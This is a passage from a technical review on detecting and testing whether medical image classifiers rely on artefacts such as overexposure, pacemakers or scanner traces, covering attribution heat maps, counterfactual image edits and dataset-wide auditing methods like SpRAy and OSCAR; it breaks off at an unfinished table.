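The weight on a suppressor can even exceed the weight on the useful feature. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the useful feature is the label plus noise with standard deviation s₁. The other feature is only noise, with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises have a correlation of c. The best linear classifier sets the weights in this ratio:

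w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

When the correlation is 0.8 and s₁ is twice s₂, the ratio is −1.6, so the feature that carries no information about the label has the larger weight in absolute value.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the scores that various methods produce for a two-feature problem of this kind. Several methods give the suppressor a nonzero score, and keeping only the top-ranked features does not generally solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME and SHAP among the affected methods. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods performed poorly in practice when suppressors were present.

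The classifier does depend on the suppressor's pixels, so these highlights describe it correctly, but it is wrong to conclude from them that the highlighted feature predicts the disease. Tests that delete the highlighted pixels and look for a drop in accuracy won't expose this mistake, because deleting a suppressor also lowers accuracy.

Haufe and colleagues point out that the word "use" is ambiguous here. A stronger flash raises both readings by 40 and leaves the classifier's score unchanged, but brightening only the plain retina on a computer lowers the score. The score therefore depends on the brightness of those pixels, even though the strength of the flash does not affect it.

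### A method designed to ignore suppressors

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes a correction called PatternLocal. It starts with a linear approximation of the classifier around one image, such as the one LIME produces. It then measures how each region varies with the approximation's output across similar training images. Plain retina varies with the flash but not with the output, so its score drops to zero.

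On artificial images of simple shapes, PatternLocal usually located the shapes more accurately than other attribution methods. It needs suitable training images that line up with one another. Retinal photographs roughly line up because operators frame the eye in a standard way.

PatternLocal has a different weakness as a test for shortcuts. Suppose a classifier recognises camera A by its colour processing, and camera A also produces more overexposed spots. The spots then correlate with the classifier's output across the training images, so PatternLocal could mark them even though the classifier ignores them.

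Scoring each feature by its own link with the label also has a drawback, according to *cc-Shapley* (2026), because it misses information that exists only in combinations of features. Suppose half of the chest X-rays in a collection are stored as mirror images. Neither the heart's position in the picture nor the R marker's position is any help on its own in telling whether the heart lies on the wrong side of the body, but the two together are enough. A method that considered them separately would give both a score of zero, and a developer who removed the marker would leave the classifier unable to detect the condition.

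### Evidence from medical images

The closest medical evidence partly contradicts the idea that heat maps hardly depend on the classifier. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) replaced the deeper layers of trained networks with random values and drew the heat maps again. The correlation between the old and new maps was 0.19 or lower, and negative for several networks, so what the networks had learned clearly affected the maps.

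Even so, the maps were bad at locating tumours, which covered an average of 1.6% of the image, and often missed small ones. For transformer-based networks, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, the maps often highlighted the image border. Brightness probably doesn't explain this, since the background of a brain scan is usually black. Neither finding shows whether a highlight on an artefact would distinguish a classifier that relies on the artefact from one that doesn't.

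Gjølbye and colleagues' results suggest that the influence of sharp edges on heat maps varies with the type of image. Edge filters matched or outperformed PatternLocal on some of the artificial shapes, which have crisp outlines. The same filters failed in the examples shown from brain MRI with artificial lesions, because the lesions had no clear edges. Clark and colleagues raise a related concern about medical studies that report success. Many brain lesions and cancer cells stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a method that marks whatever stands out would appear to explain the classifier's decisions.

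Papers in other specialities give similar warnings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) says that pixel-level saliency maps are highly sensitive to scanner colour and stain correction, and often emphasise edges over tissue structure. *SAIL* (2026), a study of optical coherence tomography (cross-sectional scans of the retina), cautions that heat maps may be sensitive to acquisition artefacts. These general warnings don't include a rate of false alarms. A more direct test would repeat the watermark experiment on retinal photographs, with overexposed spots in place of the logo.

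### What a highlight is worth as evidence

A highlight on an artefact is evidence of reliance only if it appears more often when the classifier relies on the artefact than when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(highlight if the classifier relies on it) / P(highlight if it does not)

Multiplying the odds of reliance before seeing the map by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

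Suppose that 20 out of 100 retinopathy classifiers rely on overexposed spots in retinal photographs, and that an attribution method highlights the spot for 95% of those 20 and 90% of the other 80. The method then gives 19 correct highlights and 72 false alarms, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. A developer who sees a highlighted spot should therefore raise the probability that the classifier relies on it from 20% to about 21%.

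A map with no highlight would be more informative, but only nine classifiers in 100 would produce one. One of those nine relies on the spot, so such a map would lower the probability that the classifier relies on it to 11%.

More maps from the same classifier don't necessarily add evidence. If the method marks bright pixels whatever the classifier does, 50 maps that all mark the spot have the same cause. Multiplying the odds by about 1.06 for each map, which would raise them about 15-fold, is valid only if each map is independent evidence.

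Assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, the watermark data give a rough estimate of the real ratio for integrated gradients on cats. If a "highlight" means at least 1.25 times the average importance, more than 95% of watermarked pictures would have one with both the shortcut and the balanced classifiers, a ratio of about 1.02. With a cut-off of 1.8, the share would be about 65% for the shortcut classifiers and 37% for the balanced ones, a ratio of about 1.7. But it would be about 97% for the clean classifiers, so compared with those, a strong highlight is weak evidence against a learned shortcut.

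These estimates use scores averaged over five classifiers, so maps from a single classifier would probably separate the groups less well. The textbook experiment with the white square implies a far higher ratio, because the peak never fell on the square for the classifier trained without it. The ratio therefore depends on the method, the artefact and what counts as a highlight. A developer could estimate the ratio by repeating Zhou and colleagues' dry run with several classifiers that rely on the artefact and several that don't, and counting how often the maps highlight the artefact in each group.

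## Testing reliance by editing or masking the image

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on an artefact can change only the artefact, run the same classifier again and see how far the score moves. This is a more direct test than judging from a highlight. Swapping the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays and painting the coloured patches out of skin images were both tests of this kind. Researchers call the edited copy a counterfactual image, because it shows how the picture would have looked if one thing had been different.

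### The edit and the numbers to report

The developer starts with images that contain the artefact, ideally a few hundred. For each one, they record the classifier's score, remove the artefact and record the score again. With F for the classifier's score, xᵢ for an original image, x′ᵢ for its edited copy and n for the number of images:

average change = (1/n) × Σ (F(x′ᵢ) − F(xᵢ))

The other number to report is the share of predictions that flip, meaning the image's score crosses the decision threshold in either direction. The same trained classifier has to score both versions of each image. This was not the case in the experiment with covered lettering on wrist X-rays, where a new network scored the covered images.

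Almost any edit changes the score a little, so the developer also needs a control edit, such as the same repair on an equal area of retina without an artefact. The table uses invented numbers for five retinal photographs with an overexposed spot like the one Xu and colleagues describe, and a threshold of 0.5.

| Photograph | Original score | Spot replaced | Change | Equal area elsewhere replaced | Change |
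|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.90 | −0.02 | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.41 | −0.17 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.44 | −0.19 | 0.64 | +0.01 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.12 | −0.23 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| E | 0.47 | 0.53 | +0.06 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| Average | | | −0.11 | | −0.01 |

Replacing the spot lowers the score by 0.11 on average and the control edit lowers it by 0.01, so about 0.10 is due to the spot itself. Replacing the spot flips three of the five predictions (B, C and E), and the control edit flips none.

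The two measures can give different results. Photograph D has the largest change but doesn't flip, because its score was already below the threshold. If the clinic used a threshold of 0.2, D would be the only one to flip. A report of flipped predictions therefore has to include the threshold. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, as E partly cancels the others here. The average change, ignoring sign, is 0.13.

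### Hiding the anatomy

A developer can also hide the anatomy and leave everything else visible. If the classifier still works, it must be using something outside the hidden area, and the developer doesn't have to guess beforehand what that is. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest and 1,345 retinal photographs from Chákṣu, both public collections.

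The researchers made five versions of each image, including the whole image. Two had the lungs (or, in the eye, the optic disc) blacked out, either along the outline or under a rectangle. The other two showed only the lungs or disc, cut out in the same two ways. The rectangle is useful because a black shape that follows the lungs exactly still shows their size and shape. The researchers trained separate classifiers on each version, then tested every classifier on all five.

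In a 2024 preprint, Sourget and colleagues report results for a classifier trained on whole X-rays to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. Its AUROC was 0.86 when the lungs were hidden and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when only the lungs were visible. With a rectangle around the lungs visible, the AUROC was 0.91.

Part of this result has explanations other than shortcuts. Fluid around a lung can lie outside the lung's outline, so it may still be visible after the lungs are removed. The lungs alone do contain evidence, since classifiers trained on them reached at least 0.85 on images of the same kind. The classifier trained on whole X-rays had never seen lungs cut out on a black background, which may partly explain its 0.47.

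The classifiers trained with the whole rectangle hidden also scored at least 0.85 for effusion, and at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple formula given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks drew on more than these three variables. This shows that the edges of the image contain information about the label, but not how much the classifier trained on whole images uses that information, since it is a different network.

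Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 X-rays, three for each combination of condition and version. The resident found two of the 35 cases of disease in the images with hidden lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which was still in view. This makes it less likely that the networks were using ordinary signs of disease outside the hidden area, although a single reader can't rule out signs that people don't know about.

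### The right region and the wrong feature

The results for eye photographs were more reassuring at first. The task was to detect glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc. The table shows the AUROC for classifiers trained and tested on the same version of the photographs.

| Visible part of the photograph | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut out along its outline | 0.78 |
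| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

The classifiers needed the disc, as they should, but the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Doctors look at how much of the disc is taken up by the cup, a pale hollow in its centre. Sourget and colleagues tested for reliance on size by enlarging the cut-outs for one group of patients at a time. When they enlarged the glaucoma cut-outs, the AUROC of the classifier trained on discs alone rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried and stayed there at larger ones.

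The heat maps, made with SHAP, had marked the disc. They were right about the location, but they could not show whether the classifier was measuring the cup or only the size of the disc. (They also marked the border of the photograph, where the three cameras in the collection leave different lettering and cropping.)

The enlarged cut-out is an imperfect test because it widens the window to include a ring of surrounding retina, without enlarging the disc. A classifier trained on cut-outs can learn to use the width of the window, a clue that doesn't exist in a whole photograph. Enlarging the disc itself in a whole photograph would better test the classifier that a clinic would use.

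Sourget and colleagues also compared the network's internal values for whole and masked images, but this was a poor substitute for checking the score. Hiding the disc barely changed these values (a similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same pattern), while hiding everything else changed them a lot (0.69), which would suggest that the disc is unimportant. The researchers suspect that the similarity mostly reflects how many pixels two images share.

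### Removing a pacemaker with a diffusion model

A black box is too crude a mask for a pacemaker, because the device lies over the chest and has wires running to the heart. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2024) instead used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time.

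To edit a pacemaker out of an X-ray, the researchers first add enough noise to blur the image's details. The model then removes the noise in steps. At each step, a separate network that detects pacemakers steers the image towards "no pacemaker", and a penalty keeps it close to the original. From halfway through, the software also compares the image with the original, keeping the changes where the two differ clearly and copying the original everywhere else. Steering towards "pacemaker" instead adds one to the X-ray of a patient who has none.

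Weng and colleagues then trained disease classifiers with a known degree of reliance on the shortcut by choosing how many diseased images had it. In the 75% sets, for example, 75% of the diseased images and 25% of the healthy ones had the shortcut. They scored every test image before and after the edit.

| Disease and shortcut | Diseased training images with shortcut | Average size of change | Average fall when removed | Average rise when added |
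|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Skin cancer, ruler markings | 100% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

The changes grow with the strength of the link in the training data, as they should if the edits measure reliance. The 50% rows show how much the editing itself disturbs the scores. For pacemakers, an edit changed the score by an average of 0.12 even when the pacemaker was unrelated to the disease in the training data, but the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out. That 0.12 is close to the 0.15 for a classifier trained with a link. The average fall in score when the pacemaker was removed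 separates the two classifiers much more clearly, at −0.01 against 0.14.

The chest drain results show why it's worth testing both removal and addition. The classifier trained on the 100% set depended heavily on drains, since its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on test images where drains were equally common in both groups. Yet removing a drain lowered the classifier's score by only 0.04, while adding one raised it by 0.22. Removal may have had less effect because drains are long and thin, and the generator left traces of them behind.

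A SmoothGrad heat map for an X-ray of a patient with a pacemaker marked the pacemaker among several other areas, so an expert had to decide whether it mattered. Editing the pacemaker in the image measures its effect on the classifier's output. Editing can also separate two clues that occur together, which comparing AUROCs can't do. If patients with pacemakers usually also have a particular text marker on their X-rays, the AUROC falls when either clue stops predicting the diagnosis, but a developer can edit one clue and leave the other in place.

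### Removing the scanner site from the network's values

Weng and colleagues designed their method for objects at specific places in the image. A brain scanner affects the whole scan, so there is no object to paint out. In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis* (2026), Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues edited the network's internal values instead of the pixels.

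One study trained a classifier to detect Parkinson's disease in MRI scans of 835 people from nine sites, 426 of whom had the disease. The researchers then trained a generative model on the values in the classifier's second-to-last layer and used it to remove the influence of the site from those values. This lowered the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65. When they removed the influence of the patient's sex instead, the AUROC changed by only 0.004.

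This test measures how much the prediction suffers without site information, so it goes further than showing that a network's internal values contain that information. However, it produces no edited scan to inspect. If the disease looked different at different sites, or if the generative model removed some real signs of disease along with the site information, the drop of 0.09 would overstate the shortcut. Removing information about sex had only a small effect, which is some evidence that the procedure doesn't damage the classifier in general.

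### Letting the generator find the candidates

In the tests described so far, someone had to choose what to edit. A generative model can instead search for image changes that alter the classifier's score, and people can then work out what has changed. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this method in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023) to examine five skin cancer classifiers, including two from smartphone apps.

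For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on dermatoscope images and another on ordinary photographs. Each generator makes two versions of a picture, one that the classifier scores as benign and one that it scores as malignant. The researchers had to modify an existing technique because it could also change features that had no effect on the score. They discarded pairs whose scores didn't fall on opposite sides of the threshold and pairs with visible flaws, which left pairs for 100 dermatoscope images and 92 photographs for every classifier.

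Two dermatologists then compared the pairs without knowing which version was which. They chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, a feature dermatologists also use. But the background skin also differed. For one classifier, one version had pinker skin in 42% of the pairs of dermatoscope images.

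The pinkness often covered the whole image evenly, which suggested that it came from lighting or the camera's colour balance. DeGrave and colleagues could test this without a generator, because a colour shift can be calculated exactly. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and ran the classifiers again. DeepDerm, a copy of a well-known academic classifier, scored pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma, one of the apps, scored them as more malignant. Both results matched what the dermatologists had seen in the generated pairs. The largest change was a fall of 0.17, for DeepDerm.

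A heat map would have helped little here. The tint has no specific location, and pigment, texture and colour overlap on the same patch of skin, so a highlight on the lesion could reflect any of them. Darker background skin shifted the scores towards malignant, but the generated pairs could not show whether the classifiers were responding to darker lighting or to darker skin, a distinction that matters a great deal to patients. The number of pairs in which a feature differs is also a poor measure of its effect, because dermatologists may overlook a faint difference that changes the score a lot.

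### Eyeliner and dark X-rays

Researchers at Google wanted to separate the features that such a generator mixes together. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) describes their method in four stages. First, they train a classifier and continue only if its AUROC is about 0.8 or higher. Next, they train an image generator on the same pictures and check that the classifier gives its copies the same scores as the originals. They then turn the generator's internal settings up and down one at a time, and keep those that most often change the score by more than 0.15. Finally, a panel that includes doctors, engineers and social scientists looks at the altered images and discusses what each setting does and why it might be linked to the label.

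One classifier estimated from photographs of the front of the eye whether a person had low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Its score rose when the blood vessels on the white of the eye were fainter, a known sign of low haemoglobin, and also when eyeliner was thicker. Thicker eyeliner also raised the network's score for "female", and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that make-up was a proxy for age and sex.

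Another classifier used the same kind of photograph to detect poorly controlled blood sugar. A paler eyelid margin raised its score, and the panel thought this might be a real effect of diabetes on the glands there. A heat map that marked the eyelid margin would look much the same whether the classifier was responding to paleness or to eyeliner. Lang and colleagues say that editing the image shows "what" has changed as well as "where".

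This classifier also gave lower scores to people with a thicker pale ring around the cornea. The panel had expected higher scores, because the ring is more common in older people, whose blood sugar tends to be higher. They attributed the result to how the data had been collected. The photographs came from an eye screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained in it were probably healthier than most.

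The finding closest to an exposure fault came from chest X-rays, where darker images got higher scores for "abnormal". The panel suspected portable machines, which vary more in exposure and which hospitals use for patients too ill to stand. (The paper's summary calls these images underexposed and its results section calls them overexposed, but both refer to the same setting.)

In retinal photographs, wider veins raised the score for being a smoker and narrower arteries raised the score for high blood pressure. Both links were already known, which suggests the method can find real signs as well as confounders.

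Lang and colleagues present these results as hypotheses and say that the method was not designed to establish causes. An easy way to check the eyeliner result would be to photograph the same volunteers with and without eyeliner on the same day and run the classifier on both pictures. The method works best on images with standard framing, and the experts couldn't explain some of the changes it found.

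### Images unlike any in the training data

A classifier may react to an edit because the edited image looks strange, as it may when LIME or SHAP hides patches. One check is to cover an equal area elsewhere in the image with the same filling. Another is to repeat the test with different fillings, such as grey, a blur and painted-in tissue. If the average change in the classifier's output depends heavily on the filling, the test has measured the effect of the filling as well as that of the artefact.

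Generated edits look more natural. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025), ophthalmology experts could hardly tell edited retinal images from real ones. But a network may respond to traces that experts don't see, as happened with the photoacoustic machines.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises a different objection. When a generator produces a convincing image of the opposite diagnosis, it can be hard to tell whether the changes reflect the classifier or what the generator has learned about how such images look. The paper therefore uses no generator and builds the edit from the parts of the image that affect the classifier's output. But an image that is close to the original and that this classifier assigns to the other class may not look realistic, so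 this method makes strange images harder to avoid.

In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026), researchers edited tissue images to change a classifier's prediction for a genetic feature of tumours, then showed the edited images to three independent classifiers. The scores from all three moved in the same direction, so the edits had not just exploited a quirk of one network. However, agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut, because classifiers trained on similar data can learn the same one.

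### Edits that change more than the artefact

Pacemakers are more common in people with enlarged hearts, so a generator that learns from X-rays may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. The score would then fall because the heart looks smaller, which is a valid medical reason, and the test would wrongly attribute the drop to the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training their pacemaker detector only on diseased patients and restricting the changes to a small area. They acknowledge that some edits still changed more than they should.

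Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, use three checks that would suit any generated edit:

- Ask the generator for no change, and see whether the same image comes back.
- Make a change and then reverse it, and compare the result with the original.
- Use separate classifiers to confirm that the intended feature has changed and that others, such as age and sex, have not.

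For the last check, Xing and colleagues edited images to change only the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam classifier detected the new direction in 99.6% of images, but the output of the classifier for fluid around the lungs matched the patient's original status in only 72.6%. Three other kinds of generator did about as badly, at 71% to 76%. Some of these mismatches must be the fluid classifier's own mistakes, and knowing its accuracy on unedited images would help show how many. Until then, a changed diagnosis after such an edit could mean that the classifier being tested relies on beam direction or that the edit added or removed some fluid.

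A developer can extend the no-change check to the diagnosis by running the disease classifier on a copy of the image that has passed through the generator with no edit requested. The change in score from the original shows the generator's own effect. This serves as a control for generated images, as painting over an equal area elsewhere does for a painted patch.

### Adding overexposure to a good photograph

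Any repair of an overexposed optic disc is a guess, because the clipped detail is gone. The developer can make several plausible repairs and report the range of scores. If every repair lowers the score from 0.90 to between 0.58 and 0.65, the choice of repair doesn't matter much. If the scores range from 0.55 to 0.92, the result depends too much on that choice for the test to show whether the classifier relies on the overexposure.

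Adding overexposure to a photograph needs much less guesswork than removing it. Software can multiply the brightness of a well-exposed disc by 1.5 and cap the result at 255. Pixels at 100 and 160 become 150 and 240, and pixels at 180 and 220 both become 255. The edit removes detail without having to invent any, and the original photograph shows what the eye looks like with the correct exposure. The imitation isn't perfect, because stray light also adds haze and cameras usually don't store brightness in proportion to the light. It also tests the effect of adding a spot to a good photograph, which may differ from the effect of a spot that was there from the start.

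Photographing the same eye at different flash settings avoids the need to edit the image. An operator could take two pictures at the normal setting and one at a higher setting that clips the disc. The difference in score between the two normal pictures shows how much the score varies with small movements of the eye and camera. If overexposure affects the score, the bright picture's score should differ from theirs by more than that. The operator would have to vary the order of the pictures, since each flash makes an undilated pupil shrink.

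*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes ScanGen, a study that imaged the same tissue specimens on different scanners. Its classifier predicted changes in *EGFR*, a gene involved in lung cancer. Because the specimens were the same, differences between patients can't explain why the predictions varied between scanners. A measure of this variation fell from 0.389 to 0.121 after the researchers trained the network to represent each specimen similarly regardless of the scanner, and the AUROC rose from 0.738 to 0.768.

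## Searching whole data sets for artefacts and retraining the classifier

To run an edit test, a developer must already suspect a particular artefact. Developers often look for one by scrolling through heat maps, which is a poor way to search. Suppose 2% of the images carry a scanner's timestamp and the classifier relies on it. A developer who opens 50 random heat maps has a 36% chance of seeing no timestamp, and would need to open 149 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, add that a heat map may not reveal a shortcut in every image, even when the classifier uses it consistently.

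Software can pool thousands of heat maps instead. Pooling averages out errors that vary from map to map, but not errors that all the maps share. If the attribution method marks bright structures whatever the classifier does, as the watermark experiments suggest, the pooled result will mark them too. The result therefore needs to be compared with one from a classifier that doesn't use the artefact. After any repair, the classifier's predictions also need to be tested, because heat maps can improve when the predictions don't.

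### Clustering heat maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), an early method for pooling attribution maps across a data set, in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner.) SpRAy makes a layer-wise relevance propagation map for every image in a class and groups similar maps. A person then looks at a few images from each unusual group. Applied to a public collection of everyday photographs, SpRAy revealed that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark, which was on about 20% of the horse pictures.

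SpRAy compares maps pixel by pixel, so it groups them by where the highlights are. Hinns and Martens point out that images with a watermark that appeared in different corners would probably end up in several separate groups. Pahde and colleagues had this problem with skin images. SpRAy grouped the images with a black microscope border, which is always in the same place, but scattered the images with rulers. The ruler images formed a group when they clustered the relevance scores of the network's internal values instead of those of the pixels.

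An artefact can also be too common to stand out as an outlier. When Pahde and colleagues added static to half of the heart recordings of patients with one condition, the affected recordings formed a group that looked like normal behaviour.

Even when SpRAy finds a clear group, a person still has to decide whether it shows a shortcut or an unusual form of the disease. SpRAy also doesn't compare the classifier with a second one. If the attribution method always marks white lettering, the X-rays with lettering will form a clear group whether or not the lettering affects the classifier's diagnosis.

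### Comparing three classifiers

OSCAR, a method from Achara and colleagues, builds in the missing comparison. The developer chooses an attribute that might be a shortcut, such as the patient's sex or the scanner, and needs to know its value for every image. OSCAR then uses three classifiers:

- the audited classifier, which predicts the disease and may have learned the shortcut
- a balanced classifier, which predicts the same disease but trained on data in which the disease was about equally common for each value of the attribute
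- an attribute classifier, which predicts the attribute itself from the image

All three classifiers process the same test images, and an attribution method (Grad-CAM by default) makes a heat map for each prediction. OSCAR divides every heat map into the same regions, averages the scores in each region and ranks the regions from most to least important. It then takes each region's median rank over all the test images, which gives one ranking of regions per classifier.

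If the audited classifier relies on the attribute, its ranking should resemble the attribute classifier's. But two rankings can also be alike because any chest X-ray classifier looks mostly at the chest, or because the attribution method favours certain regions. The main statistic, a partial correlation, therefore removes whatever the balanced classifier's ranking can explain. With T for the audited classifier, S for the attribute classifier, B for the balanced one and ρ for the correlation between two rankings:

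partial correlation = (ρ_TS − ρ_TB × ρ_SB) / √((1 − ρ_TB²) × (1 − ρ_SB²))

The table shows invented rankings for an X-ray with six regions, where the attribute is the scanner. The last two columns are alternative results for the audited classifier.

| Region | Balanced classifier | Scanner classifier | Audited classifier, sound | Audited classifier, relies on scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner with lettering | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
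| Left lung | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Right lung | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Heart | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Diaphragm | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Shoulders | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The sound classifier's ranking has a correlation of 0.71 with the scanner classifier's, but a partial correlation of −0.06. The two rankings are therefore similar because of what both share with the balanced classifier's. For the classifier that relies on the scanner, the correlation is 0.94 and the partial correlation is still 0.85.

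OSCAR also calculates how much each region contributes to the partial correlation. In this example, the heart accounts for 68% of the 0.85 correlation and the lettering for only 5%, although every heat map marks the lettering most strongly. A highlight that appears for all the classifiers contributes little to the correlation, a protection that SpRAy lacks.

This protection can also make OSCAR miss real reliance on an artefact. Suppose the audited classifier uses the lettering, but the attribution method ranks the lettering first for every classifier because it is bright. Reliance can't raise that rank, so OSCAR could miss it. Scores that kept their magnitudes, instead of being converted to ranks, could still differ between classifiers.

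### What OSCAR found in medical images

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on chest X-rays and brain scans. The attribute was always the patient's sex, so the results show only indirectly how well OSCAR would detect a shortcut based on the scanner.

The X-ray classifiers were trained to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The audited classifier's training set had 5,000 images with an effusion, 4,975 of them from women, and 5,000 without one, 4,975 of them from men. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 with one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 with another, depending on how the researchers divided the image into regions. For Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, it was 0.89, with a training set that included only two women with the disease and only four healthy men.

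The researchers weakened the link by raising the share of X-rays that broke the pattern from 0.5% to 40% in steps, and the partial correlation fell towards zero. This is more convincing evidence because it shows that OSCAR's results depended on how the classifier had been trained, whereas many single heat maps barely change with training.

But the problem was also visible in the classifier's accuracy. The researchers used test images with equal numbers of men and women, and measured accuracy separately for each sex with and without an effusion. In the worst of these four groups, the audited classifier was right on only about 26% of images, and this figure also improved as the link weakened. Calculating this accuracy requires the same labels as OSCAR but no heat maps.

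OSCAR also locates the shortcut within the image, and the researchers tested this by reducing the influence of the regions it identified. On photographs of faces, where gender was a shortcut for hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75% with one network. Shuffling the region scores left it at 21% on average, so the locations mattered. On X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% with one network and fell from 35% to 33% with the other. Achara and colleagues suggest that the traces of a patient's sex may be spread over the whole X-ray. Many scanner traces are also spread out, so OSCAR may be better at detecting reliance on a scanner than at showing where to fix it.

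OSCAR also assumes that the images line up, so that a given region covers the same anatomy in each one.

### Artefacts that move around the image

Hinns and Martens propose Segment Attribution Tables, which can combine heat map highlights on an object even when its position varies between pictures. A segmentation model outlines named parts of each picture, such as "eyes" or "watermark". The method averages the heat map's scores within each part, then averages the results for parts with the same name across many pictures.

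The researchers tested it on pictures of horses and zebras, with watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra pictures. The watermark ranked clearly among the most influential parts in the table once at least 15% of the zebra training pictures had one, but accuracy barely differed between test pictures with and without watermarks until that share exceeded 25%.

The researchers compared classifiers trained with different shares of watermarks, so they could see the ranking change with the training. Clark and colleagues found much less difference in their watermark experiment. One possible reason is that they dropped the signs of the scores first, while Segment Attribution Tables average the positive and negative scores within a segment before dropping the sign, so opposing scores cancel.

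A developer with one classifier would have no such series to compare, and someone still has to name the artefact. Hinns and Martens gave the segmentation model 12 names to look for, including "watermark". They did not test medical images, where the model would have to recognise things like a collimator's edge. Artefacts such as noise and blur have no outline for it to recognise.

### Searching without heat maps

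Cajas and colleagues avoid the faults of heat maps by searching the network's internal values directly. Their software, ShortKit-ML, includes more than 20 detection methods. A few use heat maps, but the 13 that they benchmarked do not. The software defines a shortcut signal like this:

I(E; A | Y) > 0

E stands for the internal values, A for an attribute such as the scanner, and Y for the diagnosis. The formula means that among patients with the same diagnosis, the internal values carry information about the attribute. One method is to train a simple classifier to predict the attribute from these values. Others are to look for clusters or for differences between the groups' averages.

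Cajas and colleagues count how many methods raise an alarm, because any single method can be wrong. On artificial data, four of the 12 methods never raised an alarm and three always did. A rule that required seven alarms gave no false positives, but it would miss the weakest signal they tried, for which only five methods raised an alarm, including the three that always do. The count is also crude on real X-rays, where exactly the same methods flagged age and race in every network, although the two attributes are very different.

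The larger problem is that an alarm may not show whether a network relies on a shortcut. Achara and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict sex from their X-ray networks' internal values. For one type of network, this classifier's AUROC was 0.924 when the network had been trained on data with the extreme link between sex and effusion, and 0.909 when the training data were balanced. A search of the internal values would probably flag both networks, but the balanced one was much more accurate in its worst group.

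ShortKit-ML also offers six ways to reduce a shortcut and evaluates them by rerunning the same detection methods. A repair could pass this check by hiding the attribute without improving the predictions, or fail it even though the classifier no longer uses the attribute.

### Finding and repairing artefacts with Reveal2Revise

Reveal2Revise finds an artefact, represents it as a pattern in the network's internal values, corrects the classifier and evaluates it again. The version that Pahde and colleagues published in 2025 also automates much of the labelling between these steps.

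To label the images that contain an artefact, the software learns the artefact's pattern from a few examples, such as a SpRAy group, and scores every other image by how strongly it shows that pattern. A person checks the highest-scoring images and corrects their labels, and the software then recalculates the pattern. For pacemakers on X-rays, the best pattern ranked images with the device above those without it at an AUROC of 0.98. A pattern from an early layer of the same network reached only 0.70, so the choice of layer matters a lot. The rankings also helped find pacemakers and rulers that earlier annotators had missed.

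One of Pahde and colleagues' four data sets contains electrical recordings of the heart instead of images.

| Data set | Task | Planted artefact | Real artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
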